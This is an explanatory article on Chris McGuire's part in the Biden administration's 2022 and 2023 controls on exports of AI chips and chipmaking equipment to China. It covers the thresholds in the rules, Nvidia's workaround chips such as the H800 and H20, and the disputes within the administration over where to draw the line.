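# Chris McGuire and the Biden Administration's AI Chip Export Controls of 2022 and 2023

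## McGuire's posts in government and what is known of their part

Chris McGuire is a former US civil servant who worked on technology policy toward China in President Joe Biden's White House. The administration issued two sets of export controls, in October 2022 and October 2023, that restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) and of the machines that make such chips. McGuire left government in 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. He has since explained and defended the two rules in podcasts, in the press and before Congress, while conceding that they had faults.

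Few of the people who worked on the rules talk about them under their own names. The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the policy in September 2025 from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Many insisted on anonymity, but McGuire spoke on the record. Demand for McGuire's account rose again in November 2026, after reports that chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had reached China through front companies. Between 16 and 24 November, CFR listed appearances with CNBC, CNN, Bloomberg, NPR and The Washington Post, among others. The reliability of McGuire's account depends partly on what McGuire was doing when the rules took shape, and there is less about this in the public record than the number of interviews might suggest.

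### Licences, agencies and the Huawei precedent

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad. Most goods don't need one. When the rules require one, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants or refuses it. The October 2022 rule set a "presumption of denial" for China, meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal.

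BIS can require a licence for sales to a particular company, by putting it on the Entity List, or for all sales of a type of product to a given country. In a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire called countrywide controls the most robust kind because a listed company could get around its listing by setting up a new subsidiary. Until the autumn of 2025, a subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS had listed it by name too. Under a countrywide control, the new subsidiary also needs a licence.

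The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in export controls alongside BIS, and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy among departments, tries to bring them all to one position. Just Security's short biography *Thomas Krueger* gives an example of this work. As an NSC director from 2020 to 2022, Krueger advised the president and the national security adviser on export controls and coordinated the departments' positions on them, including for AI and semiconductors. NSC staff cannot issue regulations, but they can strongly influence what goes into them. In 2023, the White House and the other three departments overruled Commerce on how powerful a chip American firms could still sell to China.

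The 2022 and 2023 controls both centre on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The first Trump administration turned to this obscure provision in 2020 to restrict Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. It had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the effect fell well short of what officials had promised. Suppliers argued that their goods were not US exports because they were never shipped from the United States, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China.

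The most important supplier was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for designers around the world. Huawei designed its chips, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and nothing passed through the United States. But TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American machines. Under the rule, the use of those machines gave the United States jurisdiction over the finished chips, so the Commerce Department could stop TSMC from selling them to Huawei.

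McGuire said on ChinaTalk that losing access to TSMC hurt Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910A, which TSMC made, had better specifications on paper than the leading Nvidia chip of its day. After the cut-off, McGuire said, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse.

The first Trump administration had also restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment. McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, listed three steps: an Entity List entry for the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, a Dutch agreement in 2019 to withhold the most advanced lithography machines from all of China, and an Entity List entry in 2020 for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The two Entity List entries targeted named firms, which fits the mostly "actor-based" approach described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.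 The Biden staff used the same tool on a larger scale. McGuire said in a 2026 podcast, CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that the Huawei measure had kept one company from getting any chips, and the new policy was that "the whole country can't get certain types of chips".

### From arms control to chips

McGuire worked on nuclear weapons policy before chip export controls. After Pomona College, a master's degree in public policy at Harvard and a job at the consultancy McKinsey, McGuire joined the State Department and took on its US-Russia nuclear portfolio. This covered the New START treaty, which limited long-range weapons, and the INF treaty, which banned a class of shorter-range missiles. McGuire reports overseeing the American withdrawal from the INF treaty. McGuire's grandfather, a specialist in children's blood diseases, lived in Hiroshima from 1947 to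 1949 and helped to show that exposure to the atomic bomb caused leukaemia.

McGuire chose to move into technology, and told ChinaTalk that nuclear weapons had come to look like the last century's strategic competition and that the habit of explaining highly technical measures to a secretary of state carried over directly to AI. To make the move, McGuire had to work around the State Department's expectation that its civil servants remain experts in one field. McGuire spent years on "detail", the government's word for a loan to another office, and stretched the permitted time so far that it became a joke inside the department. One of the posts was at the Defense Department, as a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

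McGuire was also director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," McGuire told The Wire China, and the Huawei case had just shown that the government had the legal means to use it.

The commission's final report went to Congress in 2021 and recommended export controls on China. It urged Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan toward a default policy of refusing China the advanced lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. It also set the aim of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, so the policy that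 followed went further than the commission had. The commissioners made the recommendations, and McGuire held a research title.

McGuire then joined the Biden White House, at first in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Dean Ball, who worked in the same office under Trump in 2025, told the interview series Statecraft that it has "no formal power", controls no budget, and tends to become the NSC's junior partner on technology. Under Biden, however, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024), Matheny was both the office's deputy director and the NSC's coordinator for technology. This gave science office staff who wanted to work on chips easy access to the NSC.

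McGuire then joined the NSC staff. The biography on CFR's website, *Chris McGuire*, dates this post from 2022 to 2024 without giving months, and McGuire said in the 2026 podcast that it lasted "almost three years". Both can be right only if the post began early in 2022 and ended near the end of 2024. McGuire was therefore almost certainly on the NSC staff when the first rule came out on 7 October 2022 and when the second came out on 17 October 2023.

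The sources cited here do not show which NSC post McGuire held on either of those two days. McGuire's known title there is deputy senior director for technology and national security, one rank below the head of the directorate that handled semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The page for a December 2025 CSIS podcast, *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, gives that title for the whole period from 2022 to 2024. But McGuire described serving at the NSC "including as" deputy senior director, which suggests at least one other post, presumably an earlier and more junior one. It is therefore not established that McGuire was already deputy senior director when the October 2022 rule came out.

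McGuire was back at the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term, still analyzing Chinese chip production, and joined CFR later in 2025. By CFR's count, McGuire served under three presidents and in four administrations. McGuire held career posts and was not a political appointee who arrived and left with Biden.

### Who designed the rules

The broadest claim about McGuire's role comes from an employer, CFR. According to CFR's biography, McGuire "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's strategy for protecting American technology. The biography includes in that strategy "all" export controls on semiconductors and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), as well as the screening of foreign investment in the United States and the policy on American investment abroad. Taken literally, this is a very large amount of policy for one staff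 member. CFR's notice of McGuire's appointment uses the same two verbs but not the word "all".

McGuire was more modest before Congress, describing "working to develop" such policies at the White House, the State Department and the AI commission. In the same testimony McGuire attributes the actions to the Biden administration or Commerce, and on podcasts McGuire mostly says "we". Testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, published in January by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), describes McGuire as "a former U.S. official who worked on AI policy". Julia Curlee, a former CIA officer who also served at the NSC, interviewed McGuire for the legal and security publication Lawfare in November 2026. Curlee (2026) introduced McGuire as a former NSC colleague "who worked on AI export controls". Curlee was in a position to know if McGuire had been the main author and did not say so,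 though a one-line introduction is not where anyone would settle the question. The topics Curlee listed for the interview were the smuggled chips and what Congress should ask Nvidia. The CSIS podcast gave about nine minutes to McGuire's career, but its published summary contains no claim about authorship either.

The best evidence is The Wire China's reconstruction, because it draws on many officials, most of whom had no reason to promote McGuire. It describes him as one of a group. McGuire came from the AI commission. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had led, where they had co-authored reports on controlling the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 these four and Matheny were all in the administration, working in the NSC and the science office. Buchanan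 was the NSC's director for technology and national security before becoming the White House special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

Several former officials singled out Chhabra from the group as a key architect of the policy, who won the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The article separately says that Khan helped design the controls. It names McGuire among the staff who turned the earlier ideas into a plan.

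The timing also makes it less likely that McGuire had a leading role in the first rule. Staff had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and the plan grew to include AI chips and the foreign direct product rule. By the end of 2021 it was far enough along for Sullivan to ask, at a Christmas party, why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, about when McGuire joined the NSC. So the main choices behind the October 2022 rule date from McGuire's time in the science office, when Matheny and Buchanan already had NSC posts. McGuire had been at the NSC for more than a year and a half by the time of the October 2023 revision, so a large role in that rule is more plausible.

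The word "crafted" also blurs the difference between coordinating a policy and drafting a regulation. NSC staff convene the departments, present options to the national security adviser and the president, and make sure the departments carry out the decision. BIS has to turn that decision into legal text, with definitions and technical limits that a company's lawyers can apply to a particular chip, and then issue it. Thea Kendler, who was assistant secretary for export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that deciding what to control and what to leave alone was "a fraught process". Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in October 2022: "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." CFR's biography itself uses "coordinated" to describe McGuire's work at the NSC.

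The division was not strict. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra and the White House staff took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go", which suggests they had views on the law as well as on strategy. McGuire may well have argued over particular definitions, but nobody has published a draft, memo or recollection that shows which ones.

McGuire's remarks about the rules' loopholes give the best inside view of McGuire's position. Asked on ChinaTalk why outsiders could spot gaps within days that the government took six or twelve months to close, McGuire answered that there were "things that some of us tried to fix and weren't able to", sometimes because American industry objected and sometimes because allies would not agree. The answer suggests that McGuire took part in the argument but did not have the deciding vote. McGuire is about as good a witness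 as the public has to what the White House staff wanted from the rules, though Kendler or Estevez would be a better one on why Commerce wrote a given clause the way it did.

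## The October 2022 rule

The rule BIS released on 7 October 2022 restricted the sale of powerful AI chips to China, the supply of lesser chips to Chinese supercomputers, and the sale of chipmaking equipment to China's more advanced factories. It also limited what Americans could do for those factories, and it applied the chip limits to chips made outside the United States. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. The full legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), justified the haste over chipmaking equipment by citing an "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

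### From approval to release

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but nothing became public until the end of August. According to The Wire China, talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies also make chipmaking equipment, were moving slowly, and officials did not want to wait for them. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, the successor to its A100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. They also wanted to act while China still had trouble making advanced chips of its own.

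On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China sent planes and warships around the island and fired missiles into the surrounding sea. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made work already under way more urgent. The official denied that the controls were a direct response to it.

The government started with individual companies. On 26 August it told Nvidia that exporting the A100 and H100 to China and Russia now required a licence, effective immediately, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). It used an "is informed" letter, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) describes as rare. In such a letter, BIS tells a company that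 certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of military use, and the company then needs a licence for them. McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022) notes that Nvidia's rival AMD also reported restrictions. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales were at risk.

The letter also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022). Six weeks later BIS applied the same two tests to every company.

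The October rule came into force in stages. The equipment controls applied from 7 October, the limits on Americans' work from 12 October, and the controls on chips and supercomputers from 21 October. To avoid disrupting supply chains, BIS let non-Chinese companies keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China until April 2023 if the chips were for customers outside China.

### The chip threshold

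A chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. The first was for computing speed. A chip met it if the number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers (how many binary digits the chip uses for each one), was 4,800 or more. AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the product stays roughly the same and a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed in a different format.

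The second test measured the chip's links to other chips. A chip met it if those links could carry a total of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but not traffic between the chip and its working memory. Links matter because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, fast chips spend part of their time waiting.

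The data sheet that Nvidia (2021) published for the A100 lists 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

624 × 8 = 4,992

That is above 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is also 4,992. Its best result on the 64-bit numbers of traditional scientific computing is only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248, but BIS told companies to use the highest result that a chip can reach. BIS did not count the doubled 8-bit speed that Nvidia advertised for "sparse" models, in which many of the values are zero. The A100 also met the second test, because NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second on it.

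The rule only just covered the A100, which was 4 per cent over the first limit and exactly on the second. Given the wording of the August letter, BIS very likely started from the A100 when it set these limits.

Restricting only chips that met both tests left an obvious loophole. A chip with several times the A100's computing power but links of 590 gigabytes per second would have stayed below the threshold. Nvidia soon designed slightly modified chips for the Chinese market.

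The rule required a licence to export chips above the threshold, or computers containing them, to anyone in China, or to transfer them within the country. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. It expected the new chip controls to produce about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, out of 1,700 for the rule as a whole. The requirement did not cover "deemed exports", the legal term for sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the United States, so an American chip company did not need a new licence under this provision for its Chinese engineers.

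### Supercomputers

Thousands of weaker chips can also make a powerful computer. BIS therefore added a control based on use, which required exporters to get a licence for many chips and computers below the threshold if they knew the items would go into a supercomputer in China.

BIS defined a supercomputer by its computing power and size. The system had to reach 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and the volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor under racks six and a half feet high. Reaching 100 petaflops would take about 5,100 A100 chips running at their best 64-bit speed. The control also covered maintenance and repair, so a replacement part that could ordinarily go to China without a licence needed one if it was for a supercomputer.

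The official reason for the rule was military. BIS cited China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. The US government believed both machines had a role in nuclear weapons work.

### Chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans

One of BIS's two restrictions on chipmaking equipment was a list of eleven kinds of deposition machine that needed a licence for any buyer in China. These machines lay down the very thin films, mostly of metal, that connect the parts of a chip.

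The second control was much broader and depended on the factory. Any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory making any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one, or with transistors that are not flat
- NAND memory, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells
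- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less

A smaller number of nanometres means a more advanced generation. Exporters who did not know what a factory made still needed a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials or software, so they gained nothing by not asking. BIS also restricted items for Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment. Otherwise, China could have used American parts to build its own replacements for American machines.

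If a factory in China belonged to a company headquartered in the United States or one of the friendly countries on a list, BIS would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. This gave companies like South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips in China, a chance to keep their factories supplied.

The limits on Americans covered goods that the other controls could not cover. "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, now needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment was outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker, for example, needed a licence to service one of its machines at such a factory, even if the machine contained nothing American.

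The legal argument for this was roundabout. Congress allows the government to control Americans' activities that support certain ends, such as nuclear weapons and missiles, and the existing controls generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such an end. BIS reasoned that advanced chips can serve weapons programmes, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which ones do. It therefore announced that support for any factory above the limits could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. This may well have been one of the provisions a former Commerce official had in mind when speaking of stretching existing statutes as far as they could go.

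### Chips made abroad

To cover chips made by TSMC and other foreign manufacturers, BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei. The new version applied to AI chips bound for anyone in China.

If a Chinese company designed a chip above the threshold and wanted TSMC to make it, TSMC needed a licence under the new version to send the finished chip to China. If the Chinese company had used American design software, it also needed a BIS licence to send the production files out of China, and a foreign factory could not lawfully use files sent without one. BIS explained that Chinese-designed chips had been diverted to military use before.

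A second new version covered foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers. Besides adding these countrywide controls, BIS tightened existing ones on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and several national supercomputing centres. Supplying them with a far wider range of foreign-made products, well beyond chips above the threshold, now required a licence.

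### McGuire's account of the design

McGuire describes the rule as an extension of the Huawei policy from one company to a whole country. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, he said the rule covered only the types of chips that the Biden administration considered most important to national security.

McGuire called the equipment controls the "corollary". China could have built up its own production if the United States had stopped selling only chips, and could have kept buying from Nvidia if it had stopped selling only the machines. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes BIS giving much the same purpose on the day it issued the rule, which was to make it harder for China both to buy and to make advanced chips with military uses.

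The planning seems to have run in the opposite order, since according to The Wire China the equipment controls came first. McGuire's version matches the legal text well as an explanation of how the parts fit together, but it seems less accurate as a history of how they came about.

Former officials also recall that Biden wanted the controls narrow and told staff to "use a scalpel". The chip threshold was narrow in that it covered only a few products, but it applied to every customer in China, including universities and internet companies with no known military ties. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China at all, which he called "a strangling".

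### Acting before the allies

The new provisions gave the United States strong control over foreign-made chips but weaker control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips did not cover this equipment. The limits on US persons could deprive foreign toolmakers of American staff, but a Dutch or Japanese company could still send China its own nationals, as well as machines outside US jurisdiction. By McGuire's count, five companies make the vast majority of the most advanced equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, one company in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. An American ban alone would therefore have left China with two important suppliers.

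The White House went ahead anyway. Estevez, the head of BIS, said that month that the United States was willing to "go this alone as a down payment" while it talked to its allies. The three American toolmakers complained that the restrictions made it harder to compete with foreign rivals, as one would expect if those rivals did not yet face similar limits.

The rule seems to have worked, at least in part, as a negotiating tactic. The Wire China reports that the talks sped up after it came out. In January 2023 Sullivan received his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house, and gave them a picture of three arrows stitched together, after a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to adopt controls of their own. They still disagreed with Washington about which tools and companies to restrict and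 whether their nationals could service machines in China, and the American rules were stricter on each point. Both countries later tightened their controls, though by less than Washington wanted.

When McGuire mentioned many "quiet conversations" with Japan and the Netherlands, the interviewer, James Lindsay, replied that, judging from talks with their diplomats, the two allies would have preferred "a lot more conversation a lot earlier". McGuire disagreed, saying there had been "a lot of conversation over a long time", going back to the first Trump administration. The difficulty was the money involved. McGuire said that in 2024 chipmaking equipment was the European Union's largest export to China and Japan's second largest. American officials had argued that toolmakers would find plenty of other customers because new chip factories were going up around the world.

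Lindsay was relaying the views of unnamed diplomats, and McGuire, who had worked on the policy, was defending it, so neither is an ideal witness. They may also have been talking about different things. The Wire China confirmed that months of negotiation came before the rule, as McGuire said, but also reported that Washington released it without either government's agreement. A diplomat could reasonably resent that, however many meetings had taken place. The two ministries concerned declined to comment to The Wire China. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told the magazine that Japan's main motive was to keep China from developing military AI. Suzuki also said the government could accept lost profits but not "conflict with the United States".

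### China's first response

Many observers expected China to retaliate at once. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, recalled writing articles about how China would retaliate, then seeing reports that Beijing was fairly relaxed and thought it could manage on its own. Schneider concluded that China's leaders had not understood how serious the controls were.

McGuire similarly said that the rule surprised Beijing, which needed time to work out what tools it had to respond. In McGuire's account, this was why China did not respond directly in October 2022 but did respond in 2023 and 2024. In the meantime, China set out to make the technology at home, an approach McGuire summed up as "We're going to indigenize and we'll see you on the battlefield", meaning a commercial battlefield. McGuire called this admirable and consistent with what China had done successfully in other industries, but thought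 chips would be harder.

McGuire also gave American diplomacy some credit. The Biden administration told Beijing privately that it would keep to its stated policy on chips, that other discussions could continue, and that it had ways to penalize China heavily if China escalated elsewhere. McGuire did not say when these messages were sent, so it is unclear whether they help explain the quiet of October 2022.

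The rule cannot have been a complete surprise to Beijing. Nvidia had disclosed the restrictions on its best chips more than five weeks earlier, and Sullivan had announced in September that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible. But Beijing could not have learned from Nvidia's filing that the United States would also restrict equipment for whole classes of Chinese factories, the work of Americans there, and chips that Chinese companies designed themselves and had made in Taiwan. McGuire's account is plausible for those parts of the rule, though it is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, and he cited no Chinese source for it.

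## The October 2023 revision

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could get a fast chip back into China by slowing its links. It did this with the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era controls, puts the H800's links at 300 gigabytes per second rather than the usual figure of 400, but both are below the limit of 600.

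Neither chip lost any of the computing power that matters most for AI. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and so did the H800:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800. The A800 was on sale for nearly a year and the H800 for about seven months. During those seven months, a Chinese company could not expect to get a licence for an A100, but it could freely buy an H800 with three times the A100's computing power. BIS released a revised rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November.

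### McGuire's "big fundamental errors"

McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the first rule contained "some big fundamental errors" that "did take a long time to correct". McGuire did not list the errors but had been asked about loopholes that outsiders spotted within days, and the exemption for fast chips with slow links is the obvious candidate.

McGuire gave several causes besides the objections of industry and allies. He said that government works by compromise and that officials, especially Democrats, tend to be cautious when they are about to reshape an industry. He also said that the technology changed while officials were drafting the rule. Thea Kendler, the former BIS official, similarly told The Wire China that officials did their best with the information they had, but that it kept changing.

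This last explanation fits the A800 poorly, because Nvidia made that chip without new technology, by slowing the links on one that had been on the market since 2020. It fits the H800 somewhat better. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, around the time Biden approved the controls, and the gap that would have let through a modified A100 now also let through a modified H100, which was far more powerful.

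McGuire said that "the failure on the government's part was in its slow response", more than in having loopholes. In McGuire's view, rules for a fast-moving technology will always have some loopholes, and the government should admit this and close them quickly.

In the text of the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported receiving 43 relevant public comments on 78 topics and working extensively with its industry advisory committees on the chip limits. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and another said BIS had not seemed ready to explain it. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculations.

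But BIS could have restricted the A800 without waiting for a new rule, by sending Nvidia another letter like the one it sent in August 2022. The delay therefore looks more like a failure to agree on what to do than a lack of legal means.

### The new thresholds

BIS dropped the link-speed condition. CSIS argues that BIS had overestimated how much this condition would hold China back, and that manufacturers could get around it by understating a chip's link speed or selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

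The new rule kept the old measure of computing power, speed times bit length, and named it total processing performance. It added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Together they created two tiers of restricted chips for data centres:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
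| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needed to fit only one row. For upper-tier chips, BIS kept the presumption of denial for China. For lower-tier chips, it created an exception that let exporters notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence straight away. BIS would then decide whether the sale needed one.

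BIS treated chips for gaming and other consumer uses more leniently. These chips can be very fast, but the old link-speed condition had mostly exempted them. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the new control did not cover a chip if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its total processing performance was below 4,800. Above that figure, such a chip could still qualify for the notification procedure.

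Under the revision, a chip with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 4,800 needed a licence only if it was also dense enough, so CSIS oversimplifies when it describes the change as a cut in the computing limit from 4,800 to 1,600. The density test was meant to stop companies from dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones and selling China more of them. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia had cut its design into three equal chips, each would have had a performance of only 1,664 but the same density, so each would still have been in the upper tier. Four equal chips would have escaped the rule, because each would have had a performance of 1,248, which is below the 1,600 minimum.

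After the revision dropped the link-speed condition, only the A800's computing power counted. At 4,992, the same as the A100's, it was above the 4,800 limit, so the A800 was in the upper tier regardless of its density. The H800, at 15,832, was far above the limit.

### The dispute over where to draw the line

Four former officials told The Wire China that the administration had argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. According to one person, the Commerce Department, led by Gina Raimondo, proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three departments involved refused.

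A former senior Commerce official recalled that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and thought the company might have had more influence over where the line was drawn if it had accepted that there would be one. Raimondo supported some tightening, including extending the controls to more countries. She did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment, so the account of the proposal rests on a single unnamed source, though there is better evidence that a long dispute took place.

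The outcome made a large difference because the final rule covered most data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 2,400 or more, while a chip equivalent to the A800 would have had nearly 5,000. McGuire was on the NSC staff at the time, and so on the winning side, but The Wire China does not report what McGuire argued.

In December 2023, Raimondo publicly warned chip companies not to design around the new limits. If a redesigned chip let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia introduced such a chip within weeks.

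### The H20

The H20 came out in early 2024 and performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The lower tier began at 2,400 for a chip of moderate density. The H20 was just over 1 per cent below that threshold, and another 4 trillion operations per second would have brought it into the tier.

There was still the test for denser chips, which applied from 1,600. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of it switched off. This gave it a low density:

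2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The limit on performance density was 3.2, so the H20 would have needed a licence if it had delivered the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres. BIS had written the density test to catch small, efficient chips, and the H20 passed because it was large for its performance.

The H20 had only about a seventh of the H100's computing power, so the revised rule had some effect. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, agreed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a 2025 discussion of the chip, that it was a poor choice for training large models. But Nvidia had improved its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from and write to its working memory. This was the one important feature that BIS had not restricted. The H20 reached 4 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100 and about 3.2 for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the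 time of the discussion.

Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, the running of a model after training. Generating each word or piece of a word requires reading the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, can read all of them about 57 times per second, and an H100 about 48 times. When a chip serves one user at a time, bandwidth usually limits its speed long before computing power does, so an H20 can generate text faster than an H100, which has much more computing power. A company that serves many users together can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and computing power then matters more.

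The omission became more serious after the rule came out. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies introduced models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models need far more inference. Developers also began to use the output of one model to train the next. Heim thought both changes had made the H20 more valuable than it was when Nvidia designed it.

In December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The ban applied to memory sold separately, so Chinese companies could no longer buy it for their own processors. They could still buy the H20, which came with six stacks of it.

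### An oversight or a failure to agree

McGuire has given two explanations for why the export controls did not cover the H20. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast in 2026, he called the omission "an oversight" and described the H20 as a "workaround chip" that the Biden administration had not blocked. In the earlier CFR interview with James Lindsay, he said that "many of us" in the administration had thought the chip should be controlled, "but fundamentally it didn't happen".

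The two accounts can both be true if BIS overlooked memory bandwidth when it wrote the 2023 test and officials noticed the problem once the H20 was on sale. But "oversight" is a poor description of the year that followed, because by the end of it BIS understood the importance of memory well enough to ban exports of the memory itself. Heim's account supports McGuire's earlier version. Heim said that many officials spoke in favour of a ban, but there were too many stakeholders and differing opinions, and the administration ran out of time. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would have imposed a ban eventually.

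McGuire now thinks it was right to control the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, but still treats total computing power as the main measure of a country's position in AI. The administration left office in January 2025 without controlling the H20, more than a year after Raimondo spoke of imposing controls "the very next day."

### The ban of 2025 and its reversal

The Trump administration closed the gap in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. It did so with the same kind of letter that BIS had sent Nvidia in August 2022, and it left the 2023 thresholds unchanged.

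In July the Trump administration reversed its decision and agreed to allow the H20 sales. In August President Donald Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue, though he had first asked for 20. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had something similar. Heim disputed this, pointing out that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory and that Huawei could not make enough chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had estimated that Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while projections of H20 sales reached a million.

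The reversal did not remove the licence requirement. BIS began to approve licences for some Chinese customers. Nvidia's finance chief said in late August that the company might ship some chips without paying, because the administration had not yet put the 15 per cent deal into a legal form. An unnamed Trump official argued to The Wire China that the policy was still stricter than Biden's, under which the H20 had needed no licence. The official was right about the law, but a licence requirement does little to limit sales if the government has agreed to grant the licences.

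Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Some observers thought Beijing feared hidden "backdoors", but McGuire doubted this because China still seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would carry the same risk. He thought it more likely that Beijing was holding out for a better chip, or possibly that its leaders overestimated how many chips China could make.

### Chinese companies outside China

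The 2022 rule restricted chip exports to China, but a Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia and buy the chips there. The 2023 rule closed this route by requiring a licence for exports to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself was located. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, the purpose was to stop such companies from training AI models in data centres abroad.

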